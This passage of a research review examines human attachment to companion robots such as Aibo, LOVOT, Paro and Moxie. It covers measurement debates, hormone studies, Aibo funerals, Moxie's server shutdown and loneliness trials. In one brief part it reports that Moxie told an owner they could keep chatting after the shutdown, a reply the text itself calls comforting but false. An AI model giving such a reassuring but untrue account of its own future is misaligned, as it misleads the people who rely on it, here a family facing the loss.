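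Khan and Blagrove apply a stricter standard to soldiers who operate bomb-disposal robots than to Aibo owners. Some of these soldiers have refused an identical replacement and asked for their own machine back from repair. Khan and Blagrove class this only as an "affectional tie", noting that the refusals come from interviews held afterwards, but much of the Aibo evidence comes from interviews too. The difference is presumably that the Aibo owners actually paid, though neither situation was set up as a controlled choice.

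Researchers could test how much owners' attachment depends on the robot's body and how much on its memory by offering them a choice between the original robot, with its memory intact or erased, and an identical robot, with or without a copy of that memory. The test would be rather unkind to the owners. It could not be done with living pets because nobody can copy one animal's memories into another.

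Khan and Blagrove would count the bond as selective only if the owner still preferred the original to a duplicate with the same history. That test is debatable. One forum member reassured another that an early Aibo could be "reborn" because its owner had copied its memory stick. That member apparently identified the Aibo with its memory and would have accepted a new body. An owner who thinks this way still cares which robot she has, since she would reject a blank one, but she has a different idea of what makes it the same robot.

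The Aibo research has not tested for attachment in the strict sense, which would require owners to draw security from their robots. Such attachment to something non-human is possible in principle, since some people use their dogs as a safe haven and a secure base. An experiment could ask owners to work on an extremely hard puzzle with their own Aibo sitting silently nearby, then with an identical one, then with none. If they kept trying for longer only when their own robot was present, that would suggest it served as a secure base. So far, the evidence supports at most an "affiliative preference", and only among owners who went to the trouble of saving their own robots.

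### What happens in owners' bodies

Several teams have measured hormones, which might seem a more objective guide to a bond than interviews. The most striking result concerns LOVOT, a soft, warm robot on wheels designed to seek hugs. In *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships*, Imamura, Gozu and colleagues (2023) compared 24 women who had lived with a LOVOT for more than two months with 23 women who had never had one. The owners had about twice as much oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in social bonding, in their morning urine.

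The researchers also watched each woman spend 15 minutes with a LOVOT. Owners brought their own, and non-owners used one the researchers supplied. Owners hugged the robot for about 40 seconds on average, compared with five for non-owners. The session did not noticeably change oxytocin levels in either group. Cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, fell in both groups, by an average of 37.5% in owners and 17.1% in non-owners.

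It is unclear whether living with the robot doubled the owners' oxytocin, because the researchers had no samples from before the women bought their robots. Women with high oxytocin may have been more likely to want one. Imamura and colleagues acknowledge this. Some of them also worked for LOVOT's maker, which is a reason to repeat the study independently.

The cortisol result complicates any claim that owners respond to one particular robot, because non-owners also relaxed with an unfamiliar LOVOT. The larger drop in owners might reflect a bond with their own robot, or just greater ease with robots of that kind. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to give some owners a stranger's LOVOT. Khan and Blagrove therefore classify the findings as "non-specific regulation".

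The LOVOT study found that owners scored higher than non-owners on a "dependent attachment" scale designed for pet owners, averaging 12.1 against 10.1. Owners were also more anxious before the session, and the researchers suggested that separation from their LOVOTs might be the reason. Another possible explanation is that anxious women are more likely to buy LOVOTs. Owners also scored higher on a measure of long-term anxiety (42.5 against 37.5), though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither the attachment scores nor the anxiety before the session shows that losing the robot would harm how an owner functions.

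Nozawa and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing security. According to Khan and Blagrove, families kept a robot at home for seven days, and the researchers then recorded heart activity while a child went through a separation and a reunion. Children touched the robot more during the separation. A safe haven is something a person seeks contact with under stress, so this is the most suggestive evidence so far that a robot can serve as one.

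However, Nozawa and colleagues compared children who had a robot with children who had none. They did not offer a second, matching robot, so a child might have clung just as hard to an unfamiliar one. A week is also a short time to form a lasting bond. Khan and Blagrove again conclude "non-specific regulation", and suggest repeating the study with each child's own robot and a matched alternative.

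Only one of these hormone studies used Aibo. Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, had 19 female students attend 12 sessions with a Labrador over one month and 12 with an Aibo over another, in varying order. The sessions consisted of petting, play and simple commands. The researchers measured oxytocin before and after the first, sixth and last sessions with each partner.

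As the month went on, the change in oxytocin during a session rose with the dogs and fell with the Aibos. This overall trend was statistically significant, but the gap at the final session fell just short of significance, and that comparison included only eight women. The students also reported stronger attachment to the dogs, although this difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for the order and the students' personalities. When asked whether a companion robot could be as good as a companion dog, they answered no 79% of the time.

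This is decent evidence that Aibo is less engaging than a friendly Labrador over a month, but weak evidence about owners. The students had not chosen to buy an Aibo, and they met it three times a week in a laboratory stall, never at home. Someone who wants a robot because she cannot keep a dog might respond differently. Comparing an Aibo with a dog also doesn't show whether she would accept another Aibo.

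Changes in oxytocin are hard to interpret. Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek (2020), in *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, found that oxytocin fell in people who interacted with Paro, a robotic seal, and stayed the same in a control group. The people with the lowest levels afterwards were the most willing to meet Paro again. The researchers suggested that the unfamiliar laboratory had made people tense, which can raise oxytocin, and that the seal had put them at ease. Klumpe and colleagues read a fall in oxytocin with Aibo as a sign of stalled bonding, but it could also mean that a person was relaxing, and telling the two apart requires other evidence.

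### The case for a looser definition

Ainsworth's criteria may be unsuitable for studying attachment to robots if hardly any bond with a robot meets them. Mitchell and Jeon (2025), in *Exploring Emotional Connections*, reviewed 30 studies of emotional bonds with robots and found no settled definition of attachment. They agree that a strict standard like Ainsworth's would identify the deepest relationships, but argue that it would leave out much of what people feel towards robots. They define attachment as an emotional bond that grows through prolonged interaction, a unique robot identity and effective communication.

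On this view, bonds with robots range from weak to strong. This is a useful way to describe attachment because most owners' feelings are probably mild or moderate. A method that classed all these owners as "not attached" would miss the difference between someone who has forgotten her Aibo in a cupboard and someone who says goodnight to it. A single scale also makes it easy to follow people over time or compare designs.

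Mitchell and Jeon concluded that the instruments used in the 30 studies measure things associated with attachment but do not measure it directly. All of the studies relied on self-reports, and the questionnaires included one about romantic love and another about rapport in customer service. More than half of the studies lasted less than a day. The two that used Aibo took place in public venues or a laboratory, so they provide little evidence about ownership.

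Khan and Blagrove agree that weak ties deserve study, but would give them their own names. They object to a single scale mainly because the parts of a bond can vary independently. Research on people and animals suggests that feeling secure with a partner, being calmed by them and preferring them to others depend on different mechanisms. A single score would not show which of these a robot had produced.

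Their objection is convincing when the question is what an owner stands to lose. Suppose one owner talks to her Aibo every evening but would happily accept a new one, while another rarely plays with his but would refuse any substitute. They might get the same score on an attachment scale, but if both robots broke beyond repair, only the first owner would be satisfied with a free replacement.

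## What happens to owners when a maker withdraws support?

When a maker withdraws support, what owners lose depends mostly on whether anyone else can keep the robot running. Sony stopped repairing the early Aibos eight years after it stopped making them, and former Sony engineers then kept some running with parts from other Aibos. Moxie, a talking robot for children, relied on its maker's servers, and in December 2024 families learned that it would probably stop working within days. Both withdrawals upset some owners badly, but nobody has measured how many, or for how long.

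### How Sony's support for Aibo ended

On January 26, 2006, Sony announced that it would stop making Aibo by March, as part of a restructuring that also shrank its robotics unit, according to *Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog* (2006). Owners could still use Sony's repair service, the "AIBO Clinic". Digital Trends reported that Sony had promised customers seven years of support, but that some owners doubted it would keep the promise and feared parts would be hard to find.

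Sources disagree about when Sony stopped repairing Aibos. Ryall, in *RIP Aibo*, says support ended in 2013. Suzuki gives March 2014, as does Bishop, whose *A Profile of the Life and Inevitable Death of AIBO* describes Sony closing the last of its repair centres that month. Griffin (2015), in *Japanese hold funerals for robot dogs, after Sony lets them die*, gives July 2014.

Sony's repair policy probably explains the earliest date. Under that policy, Sony ends repairs seven years after it discontinues a product (The Japan Times, 2018). Seven years from March 2006 is March 2013, so Ryall may be giving the date when the promised support ran out. The best-supported date for the clinic's closure is a year later, in March 2014, and the July date may refer to the last repairs that Sony had already accepted.

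If this is right, Sony supported Aibo for about a year longer than it had promised. Owners were still distressed. Seven years of support is generous for a camera, but some people thought of Aibo as one of the family and had not planned for it to wear out.

Aibos kept working after the clinic closed, so an owner might not notice the closure until something broke. Hideko Mori, the Tokyo owner who preferred her Aibo to a real puppy, found out in May 2014, when hers stopped moving. "I never thought there was a limit to his life," she told Suzuki. She emailed a former Sony engineer in the dog's voice, asking if it had to die because it couldn't walk. The engineer sent her to A-Fun, an independent repair company, which had the robot working again within two months.

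### Repairs that used up other Aibos

Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, ran A-Fun and hired other former Sony engineers. One of them, Hiroshi Funabashi, supervised the Aibo repairs from his home north of Tokyo, surrounded by dozens of the robots. Owners often described the faults as "aching joints". Funabashi tried only to restore the robots to their previous condition, not to improve them.

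By early 2015 more than 180 Aibos were on the waiting list, and a repair could take months. Sony no longer supplied parts, so the only genuine ones came from other Aibos, which A-Fun's staff called "organ donors". Reusing parts could keep some owners' robots working for years, but it used up a supply that nobody was replenishing.

A-Fun therefore needed people to give up Aibos that were beyond repair, and some found this hard. According to White and Katsuno, Norimatsu had heard an "interesting Buddhist monk" on local radio and asked him to hold a memorial service. The monk was Bungen Oi, head priest of Kofukuji, a 450-year-old temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo. He held the first service in January 2015 for 19 Aibos, each with a tag showing its family and where it came from.

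The sixth service, in April 2018, was much larger. NPR reported 114 robots, while White, who attended, gives 109. They lay on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen while Oi chanted from the Lotus Sutra. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra, assisted by two robot dogs. A-Fun's staff then packed the Aibos into boxes and took them away for parts.

A-Fun did not remove any parts from an Aibo before its funeral service. Norimatsu told reporters that the aim was to "return the souls to the owners", after which the robot would be a machine whose parts the company could use. Owners often sent letters with their Aibos, giving the robot's name and describing its life. One owner was relieved that there would be a prayer. Another wrote, "Tears rose in my eyes when I decided to say goodbye", and asked A-Fun to help other Aibos.

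### What the funerals show about grief

News reports usually presented the services as funerals held by mourning owners. The letters show that some owners were mourning, but only about 0.5% of the early Aibos had received a service by 2018. NPR reported that A-Fun had held services for about 800 Aibos by then, and Sony had sold some 150,000 of the early models.

That figure counts robots that reached one repair company and is not an estimate of how many owners grieved. Some owners may have just wanted a broken machine to be useful, and a collector could have sent several. A heartbroken owner who wanted to keep the body would not appear in the count, because the robots went for parts after the service. Owners outside Japan and those whose Aibos still worked were also unlikely to appear.

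The low figure also does not prove that few owners grieved. Many of the 150,000 robots had probably broken, changed hands or been put away long before the services began in 2015. Nobody knows how many people still cared about an Aibo when it failed for good. Eight hundred services would be a lot for 2,000 such people, but very few for 50,000.

Attendance is also a poor guide to how much owners cared. About fifty people watched the April 2018 service, and A-Fun's employees outnumbered the owners, so fewer than 25 owners can have been there for more than a hundred robots. The others may have lived too far away, felt that a letter was enough, or not cared very much.

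Japan has a long tradition of memorial rites for objects, known as *kuyō*. Services for worn-out sewing needles date back at least to the Edo period, which began in 1603, and people have also held rites for dolls and everyday tools. Someone who takes old needles to a temple may be grateful for them without grieving, so a Buddhist service for a robot is weaker evidence of bereavement than it would be in a country without this tradition.

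Some scholars link the growth of such services in the late twentieth century to temples' need for new income. Kofukuji received donations from owners and from A-Fun, but Oi and Norimatsu firmly denied that money was the motive. A-Fun still had a practical reason to help owners part with their robots, since it needed the parts.

Oi insisted that his service was unlike any other priest's. He wrote his own prayer for it, which mentions the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on cybernetics, and told Suzuki that he was "thrilled" by the "interesting mismatch" between modern technology and a very conventional rite. This playfulness is central to White and Katsuno's interpretation. They argue that people at the services enjoyed treating Aibo as both artificial and alive, without needing to decide which it was. In their view, these people were not confused about what a robot is or following an ancient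 Japanese belief that objects have souls.

White and Katsuno call this attitude "amusement" and think people learn it, partly from the robots themselves. Owners added death as a fifth stage to the four Sony had programmed. The engineers had considered programming a death into Aibo but decided it would be a bad idea for an entertainment robot.

The interpretation fits the forum users who wrote about Aibo as a gadget in one posting and a companion in another. It is less useful for judging how much owners suffered. White and Katsuno spoke mainly with priests, engineers and enthusiasts. They saw soft smiles at the temple, but people also laugh at human funerals, and the smiles don't show how an owner felt while packing the robot into a box.

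The services may also have helped Sony's business. Norimatsu believed that they contributed to its decision to bring Aibo back in 2018. He was not neutral, but White and Katsuno also describe the publicity as pivotal. They warn that companies could use this kind of care against customers, for instance by collecting data about their feelings.

The funerals show that some owners wanted a respectful way to part with a robot and that some cried over it, but they don't show how common this was or whether anyone had trouble coping afterwards.

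### Jibo and the robots that need a server

A-Fun could help owners of early Aibos because those robots carried their own software. Later companion robots often relied on their makers' servers. One was Jibo, a foot-tall robot with a round screen for a face, made by a company that Cynthia Breazeal founded. The company failed, and in early 2019 Jibos played their owners a message explaining that the servers would soon be shut down.

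Christal White, a marketing director in Texas, had owned a Jibo for more than two years when it "died", according to AP. The robot had begun to annoy her by interrupting her conference calls, and she and her husband were already talking about moving it out of her home office, but she was still sad when it died. Her case suggests that owners can feel such a loss even if they aren't devoted to the robot or dependent on it.

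Anki and the maker of Kuri, two other home robot companies, also failed at around the same time as Jibo. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* described the three as among the most viable contenders in their market. Anyone who bought a companion robot in those years had a fair chance of seeing its maker go out of business.

### The end of Moxie

In 2020 the American company Embodied launched Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten. It was blue, about 38 centimetres tall, and had an animated face. It cost $799. Moxie told jokes, played games and used a large language model to hold open-ended conversations about a child's interests and feelings. New owners began with a series of "missions" that introduced the child and the robot to each other. Embodied promoted it as a way to practise social and emotional skills, and some parents of autistic children bought it for that reason.

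In early December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* gave no exact date for the end of service but said it was "likely to happen within days". The other answers were bleak:

- Moxie would not work without the company's servers, and nobody could replicate them at home.
- Embodied could not offer refunds. If someone bought the company or its assets, it would try to give priority to people who had purchased a Moxie in the last 30 days.
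- Customers who had borrowed money to buy one would have to take up the remaining payments with the lender.
- Warranties, repairs, the parents' app and customer support would all end.
- The terms of service allowed Embodied to stop without notice, so it was giving this notice "as a courtesy".

The company also supplied a letter to help parents explain the news to children. Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports finding no announcement on the company's home pages, while its shop listed Moxie as sold out. Embodied had apparently sent existing customers the link to its questions and answers directly.

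### How children and parents reacted

Videos of children's reactions spread quickly. In one, a child wailed, "I don't want her to leave," according to an extract in Longreads (2026) from Sara Harrison's reporting for MIT Technology Review. A parent wrote that their autistic child was "devastated", and another hoped that Embodied would allow "a couple days to say goodbye". CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video of a girl who was already mourning Moxie while it still worked. Someone in the video urged her to play with the robot as much as she could.

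Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a video in which an owner named Heather asks Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie replies that this would be nice because "we can keep chatting and have fun together". The reply was comforting but false, since the robot would not be able to chat once the servers went off.

Embodied carefully designed how Moxie would be introduced to a child, but did not plan its farewell. *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's messages and owners' online reactions, and concluded that the lack of a planned farewell left parents to do the emotional and technical work.

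The way a robot moves as it switches off can also affect how people react. *It was Tragic* (2025), an experiment with an industrial robot, found that people associated a poorly designed switch-off movement with death. It recorded their reactions only immediately afterwards, so it cannot show whether those reactions lasted.

The evidence on Moxie has the same gap. The distress in the videos looks real, but the videos were selected twice, by the parents who posted them and by the people who shared them. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram that found 11 different videos directly about the shutdown, though Embodied claimed to have reached tens of thousands of families. Presumably, most upset children never appeared online, and neither did those who weren't bothered.

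Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, said that members of the community had proposed subscription fees far above anything the company had considered, and Popular Science reported that some parents had suggested buying the company. Although these were only proposals, they suggest that some families valued the robot a good deal.

### OpenMoxie and a Moxie without its memories

After the outcry, Embodied released OpenMoxie in January 2025, which kept some robots working by letting owners run software at home in place of the company's servers. Only weeks earlier, the company had told owners that nobody could replicate those services locally. The robots therefore depended on Embodied's servers at least partly because of choices about design and preparation.

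According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, owners who wanted to use OpenMoxie had to install a final update before the company's servers shut down, which would happen no later than January 30. They then had to set up the software themselves. Embodied had no staff to help and referred people to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. It also disclaimed responsibility for whether the software was secure, reliable or lawful to use. Yang and colleagues dismiss the project as "damage control". That seems harsh, since it gave capable owners an option they would otherwise have lacked, but a parent with no technical experience could easily have failed to get it working.

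A new company, Moxie Robots, later acquired the rights and began reviving the robots for $39 a month. About 5% may be ineligible because they missed an update in 2022. The company did not receive Embodied's customer data, and it warns that a revived Moxie will not remember the child or their past conversations.

Families offered a revived Moxie face something close to a choice between a familiar body with a blank memory and no robot at all, and their reactions could help show what owners are attached to. A child who is happy with the revived robot might care mainly about its body and manner, while one who is upset that it has forgotten her might care more about their shared history. No published study has followed families through this. The revived robot also needs an internet connection and a subscription, so its owners could lose it in the same way again.

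### Whom the public held responsible

Yang and colleagues surveyed 72 American adults about the shutdown. Participants watched a four-minute film the researchers had made from four clips of distressed children. They then chose who was responsible, explained why in their own words, and said whether a company should have to continue the service when a child has bonded strongly with a robot.

Participants most often blamed the robot company, but many also blamed parents, software developers, marketing staff or the government. Critics of the company said it had a "failed business plan" and no contingency plan for its servers. One said it "genuinely seems insane" that the developers had made a companion robot that more or less simulated death. Those who blamed parents said the parents should have limited the time children spent with Moxie, explained that it was not alive, and arranged more play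 with other children.

Opinion was almost evenly divided on whether the company should have to continue the service, and many were unsure. Supporters suggested a final update to keep basic functions working offline, software owners could run themselves, or a fee of about $10 a month. Opponents asked who would pay if the company was bankrupt. Others thought continuing the service would prolong an unhealthy attachment, or that losing a robot could teach a child about loss, as losing a pet does.

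There is a strong practical objection to requiring a bankrupt company to run servers, but a much weaker one to requiring a company to prepare an offline mode while it still has money. This difference matters for any duty to keep the robots working, and asking only whether the service must continue tends to hide it.

The survey shows the range of opinions better than it shows how common each one is. All the participants had just watched a film of crying children, and the follow-up questions described the children as suffering, which probably encouraged people to assign blame. The film also left out OpenMoxie. Yang and colleagues report that Democrats tended to stress corporate failures and Republicans parental responsibility, but the sample included only 14 Democrats and 16 Republicans. The survey did not specifically recruit families who had lost a Moxie.

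### A slow ending and a sudden one

The Aibo and Moxie cases differ in how quickly the robots stopped, whether outsiders could repair them, and who decided when the end came.

| | Early Aibo | Moxie |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Robots failed one at a time, often years after production ended | Embodied warned of an end within days, though the servers may have run for about seven more weeks |
| Repair | Independent engineers could fix many faults with parts from other Aibos | Nobody outside the company could restore the service at first; OpenMoxie later helped owners with the skill to use it |
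| Who decided | Sony ended official repairs, but each owner chose whether to seek another repairer, keep the body or give it up | Embodied ended the service for every owner after its funding fell through |

*When robots are abandoned* (Damiano and Fleres, 2026) also compares the two cases, and argues that whether users can sustain a robot after its maker leaves depends on how the product and its support are organised. A-Fun could replace an Aibo's worn joints without asking Sony's permission each time, but a skilled mechanic with plenty of spare parts could not have kept Moxie talking, because its conversation came from someone else's computers.

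A slow ending is not always kinder. Moxie's families had a chance to say goodbye, while an Aibo could freeze without warning and leave its owner on a waiting list for months. But a slow ending gives owners more choices, and a child can let go of a working robot gradually. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 19 families who had owned educational reading robots. Four years later, 18 of them still had the robots, although the children had outgrown them. Many kept charging the robots or displayed them.

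The comparison cannot show that server dependence makes grief worse, because the cases differ in other ways that could affect how people react. Moxie talked with its users, who were mostly American children, whereas Aibo mostly barked and its best-known owners were Japanese adults. The cases do show that owners of a server-dependent robot are more exposed to a sudden loss, however fond of it they are. Users of companion chatbots are similarly exposed, as changes to Replika and GPT-4o showed.

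A company's finances also affect what owners receive when support ends. When Amazon stopped supporting the business version of its wheeled robot Astro in 2024, it offered customers a refund of the $2,349.99 price and a $300 credit, according to Popular Science. Embodied could not afford to do the same for Moxie's owners. A refund would have spared parents the financial loss, though it would not have consoled a child who missed the robot.

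### What the newer Aibo would lose

Like its predecessors, the 2018 Aibo has a body that engineers can repair, but it also relies on Sony's servers. White and Katsuno report that Izumi Kawanishi, who led Sony's robotics business, said Aibo's "essence" lives on those servers.

Without Sony's online service, an Aibo would stop maturing, and its owner would lose the online copy of its memories and the app features that depend on the service. The robot might still walk, respond to touch and find its charger, since its sensors and motors are in its body, but this is an inference because Sony has not published a list of what works offline. A repair firm like A-Fun could replace a leg, but it could not rebuild the service without Sony's software and data.

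Sony still supports the robot, as it promised in June 2026, and there is no sign that it will soon shut down the service. If it applied its seven-year repair rule from 2026, repairs would be available until about 2033. Sony has not said it will do this, and the rule may not cover servers.

Owners who can no longer keep an Aibo can give it to Sony's adoption programme, which places it in a hospital or other facility. Yoshiyuki Katsuno, who oversees the programme, told ABC News that owners feel as though they are sending off "their own child". An Aibo at a university hospital near Tokyo helps patients through long waits.

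The programme gives owners who are moving into a care home, for example, a gentler way to part with an Aibo than sending it to be taken apart, because the robot stays whole and someone else gets to enjoy it. But it is meant for owners who have to give up their robots and doesn't address what happens when the maker withdraws support. An Aibo adopted by a hospital presumably still needs Sony's servers for the same functions as one in a home, so both would lose those functions if the company turned the servers off.

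## Do robot pets help people, and do they make people dependent?

Robot pets probably make some older people in care homes less lonely and more cheerful for a few weeks, but a soft toy or a regular visitor might do much of the same good. Whether robot pets make people dependent is mostly unknown, because researchers have rarely checked on people after taking the robot away. In the most direct study, which used a small talking robot, most of the 13 users got over its removal within a week, but three took a month or more.

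### Aibo, a living dog and no visits

The main trial of Aibo, held in nursing homes, compared the robot with Sparky, a medium-sized mixed-breed dog (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008, *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes*). According to a later review, *Trends and Effectiveness of ICT Interventions for the Elderly to Reduce Loneliness*, 12 residents saw Aibo, 13 saw the dog and 13 saw neither. All had scored as lonely on a standard questionnaire, and none had serious cognitive impairment. The visits were weekly and lasted 30 minutes.

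After seven weeks, residents who had seen either the robot or the dog were less lonely than those who had seen neither. The difference between robot and dog was not statistically significant, and William Banks said they "worked almost equally well", according to Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008). But each group had only 12 or 13 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

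The comparison with no visits has a more serious weakness. Marian Banks, another of the researchers, brought Aibo or Sparky to each resident's room, but she didn't visit the third group. A lonely person might feel better just because someone friendly visits every week. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a group that she visited without Aibo or Sparky.

Reviewers also disagree about the trial's design. *Trends and Effectiveness* lists it as randomised, while *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing* lists it as a non-randomised trial of 42 residents in a single home. If it was not randomised, the groups may have differed before the visits began.

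Banks and colleagues also tested whether attachment explained the improvement. They adapted a questionnaire designed for pet owners, and residents scored high for both companions, averaging 23.1 for general attachment to Aibo and 25.5 for the dog. Aibo scored reliably lower only on items about animals' rights and welfare. But residents with higher attachment scores had not improved more than the others, so the researchers concluded that attachment did not explain why the visits reduced loneliness.

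In the argument over limits, that finding supports neither a maker's claim that people must love a robot to benefit from it nor a critic's assumption that whatever relieves loneliness also creates a bond. The finding is tentative, because with 25 visited residents the trial could detect only a fairly strong link. Each resident had also spent just three and a half hours or so with the robot or dog, and high scores after so little contact probably reflect fondness more than an affectional tie.

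### Paro in care homes

Much of the research on robot pets in care homes uses Paro, a robotic baby harp seal that weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and makes sounds like a real seal pup.

In an early study, Kazuyoshi Wada and Takanori Shibata, Paro's inventor, put two of the robot seals in the shared areas of a Japanese care house for more than nine hours a day. Residents socialised more, and urine tests suggested that their bodies were coping better with stress. The study had no comparison group, so the residents might have become more sociable for some other reason.

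Robinson, Macdonald and colleagues (2013), in *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, ran a randomised trial with 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland. One group had hour-long sessions with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks, while the other went to the facility's normal activities. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the other group. Residents talked to the seal and touched it more than they did the facility's own dog, and more of them joined in conversations about it. Comparing Paro with normal activities is fairer than comparing it with no activity. But the Paro sessions also brought residents together, and each other's company may have made them less lonely.

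*How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a systematic review, combined the Aibo trial with this one. On average, loneliness fell by 0.51 standard deviations more with a robot than without, which would be a moderate benefit. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 1.24 to an increase of 0.22, so the two trials together are compatible with a large benefit or with none.

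A more recent meta-analysis, *Digital bridges to social connection* (2025), is more favourable. It combined two studies in long-term care, one of a robotic cat and one of a robotic seal, that each compared the robot with no treatment. It found a reduction in loneliness of 1.17, but the interval was again very wide, from 0.11 to 2.24, and the two studies' results differed a lot. On balance, the evidence suggests that robot pets reduce loneliness, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

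### The same robot, switched off

A trial that compares a robot with usual care cannot say which part of the experience helps. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, dealt with this by adding a Paro that did nothing. They randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups:

- In nine homes, residents had Paro for 15 minutes three times a week, over ten weeks.
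- In ten homes, residents had the same sessions with a Paro whose robotic features the researchers had disabled.
- The other nine homes provided their usual care.

A research assistant handed over the seal with a scripted introduction, left the resident alone with it and came back 15 minutes later. The team assigned whole homes to groups, so residents were unlikely to come across another group's seal.

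The switched-off seal has the same fur, weight and face as the working one, and the same visitor brings it. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the robot's movements, sounds and responses should be the cause. People who argue for limits blame these features for the bond, so this comparison bears most directly on their argument.

Moyle's team reported effect sizes, which measure the gap between two groups in standard deviations. They counted 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the main analysis, residents looked at the working seal considerably more than at the switched-off one (0.61) and talked somewhat more (0.29). The working seal had no clear advantage over the switched-off one in mood or agitation. Compared with usual care, it increased pleasure (0.20) and reduced the agitation visible on video (0.12), but staff ratings of agitation did not differ.

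The week-by-week figures show how the response changed:

| Effect size | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure: working Paro compared with usual care | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Pleasure: working Paro compared with switched-off Paro | 0.59 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Looking at the seal: working compared with switched-off | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The moving seal eventually stopped pleasing residents more than the still one did, but they kept watching it. Moyle and colleagues suggested that novelty explained its strong initial appeal, and concluded that a care home short of money could use a soft toy instead.

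Few researchers have followed their example. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, which summarised 16 systematic reviews of robots for people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, lists usual care as the comparison throughout. Some of the benefits reported in those reviews could therefore come from having something to hold, or from the person who brings it.

One registered trial would run a similar test on LOVOT, the soft, warm robot on wheels. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) compares an active LOVOT that approaches people, a quiet one that sits still and responds only to touch, and no robot. It does not appear to have published results yet.

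### Robot pets at home

There are fewer trials in people's own homes, where most Aibo owners live. Steven Albert and colleagues enrolled 50 older people and their caregivers, and gave half of them their choice of a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy for four weeks. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025), scores for positive emotion rose from 40.7 to 45.9 in this group and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 in the group that had to wait for one. Negative emotion fell slightly in both groups.

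The caregivers who supplied these scores knew who had a robot. The robot group also started lower, so some of its rise could be a return to normal. Albert's team suggested that a future trial compare the robots with a stuffed animal. They also noticed that people who ignored their robots still showed them to visitors and talked about them, and proposed that these conversations might explain their improved mood.

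Evidence on other robots is thinner. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 review, found three studies of robot pets, all with favourable results. One relied on interviews, and another used a robotic parrot that hatched from an egg and grew up. In a pilot study of LOVOT, 15 single older adults became less lonely over time, but *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* notes that the study had no control group.

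### What happens after the robot goes

Dependence involves harm as well as fondness. Researchers could look for that harm in nearly every trial, because they eventually take the robot back. They already know how each person was doing beforehand, they have a comparison group, and they can choose when to remove the robot. They would only need to repeat their questionnaires a few days after removing it and again some weeks later.

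If the results show that people return to the level of loneliness they reported before the robot came, they have lost a benefit. If they become lonelier than that, and lonelier than the comparison group, the robot has left them worse off. Khan and Blagrove, who devised the procedure for classifying bonds with robots, also recommend planned interruptions as a test of separation distress. They warn that if the robot stays in the room but stops responding, a person may just be annoyed with a broken tool.

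Moyle and colleagues assessed residents again five weeks after the last session and found little sign that Paro's benefits had lasted, and no clear sign of harm. Staff rated the Paro group as slightly less agitated than the usual-care group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Residents who had used the switched-off seal showed less pleasure than those under usual care, which would be surprising if a robot's responsiveness is what makes people suffer when it is taken away.

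However, this follow-up could have missed a good deal of distress. Staff rated only the previous two weeks, so their ratings did not cover the first three weeks after the seal was removed. They also completed the ratings poorly. The video scores compared the second 15 minutes of a recording with the first, and the seal was absent from both halves, so a resident who was miserable throughout would have shown no change.

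In the trial videos, anger rose slightly in the Paro group in weeks 1 and 5. The team traced it to a few residents, some of whom were angry because Paro had interrupted them or because other residents kept handling it. Removing Paro was another cause. Anger when a session ends is a real drawback, but it is closer to ordinary frustration at having to stop something enjoyable than to dependence.

Researchers at Osaka University studied what happens when a companion robot is taken away. In *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023), they lent RoBoHoN, a talking humanoid robot less than 20 centimetres tall, to 13 older people for one to four months. The participants' average age was 83, and all but one lived alone at home. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement with "I feel lonely" averaged 1.77 on the day the robot was taken away and 2.77 two months later.

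It is unclear whether RoBoHoN caused this apparent harm, because the researchers had no comparison group and did not report how lonely people were before the robot arrived. A score of 2.77 might be normal for an 83-year-old living alone, in which case the robot helped for a few months and then stopped helping. Relatives and care staff, who rated the same people, saw no significant change.

The interviews are more informative. Nine people said they adjusted within a week, often because housework, health problems or day care occupied them. One had not felt lonely at all. The other three took a month or more, and one of them still thought about the robot "about seven times a day". Everyone was glad to have had it, and one formerly shy woman said she was still more open with other people after it was gone.

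A woman in a nursing home came closest to dependence. Her caregiver reported that she screamed and yelled more often after the robot RoBoHoN was taken away, especially at night, and had not got used to its absence after two months. She had screamed daily before it arrived, so it may have calmed her for a while. The caregiver did not want to bring it back, fearing that another separation would make things worse.

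The Osaka study may also have left out some of the strongest reactions. Three more people bought their own RoBoHoN when the researchers came to collect the first one, and the team excluded them because they had no period without a robot to study. These three may well have been among those who would have missed the robot most, although buying one does not prove dependence, since people also replace things they simply like.

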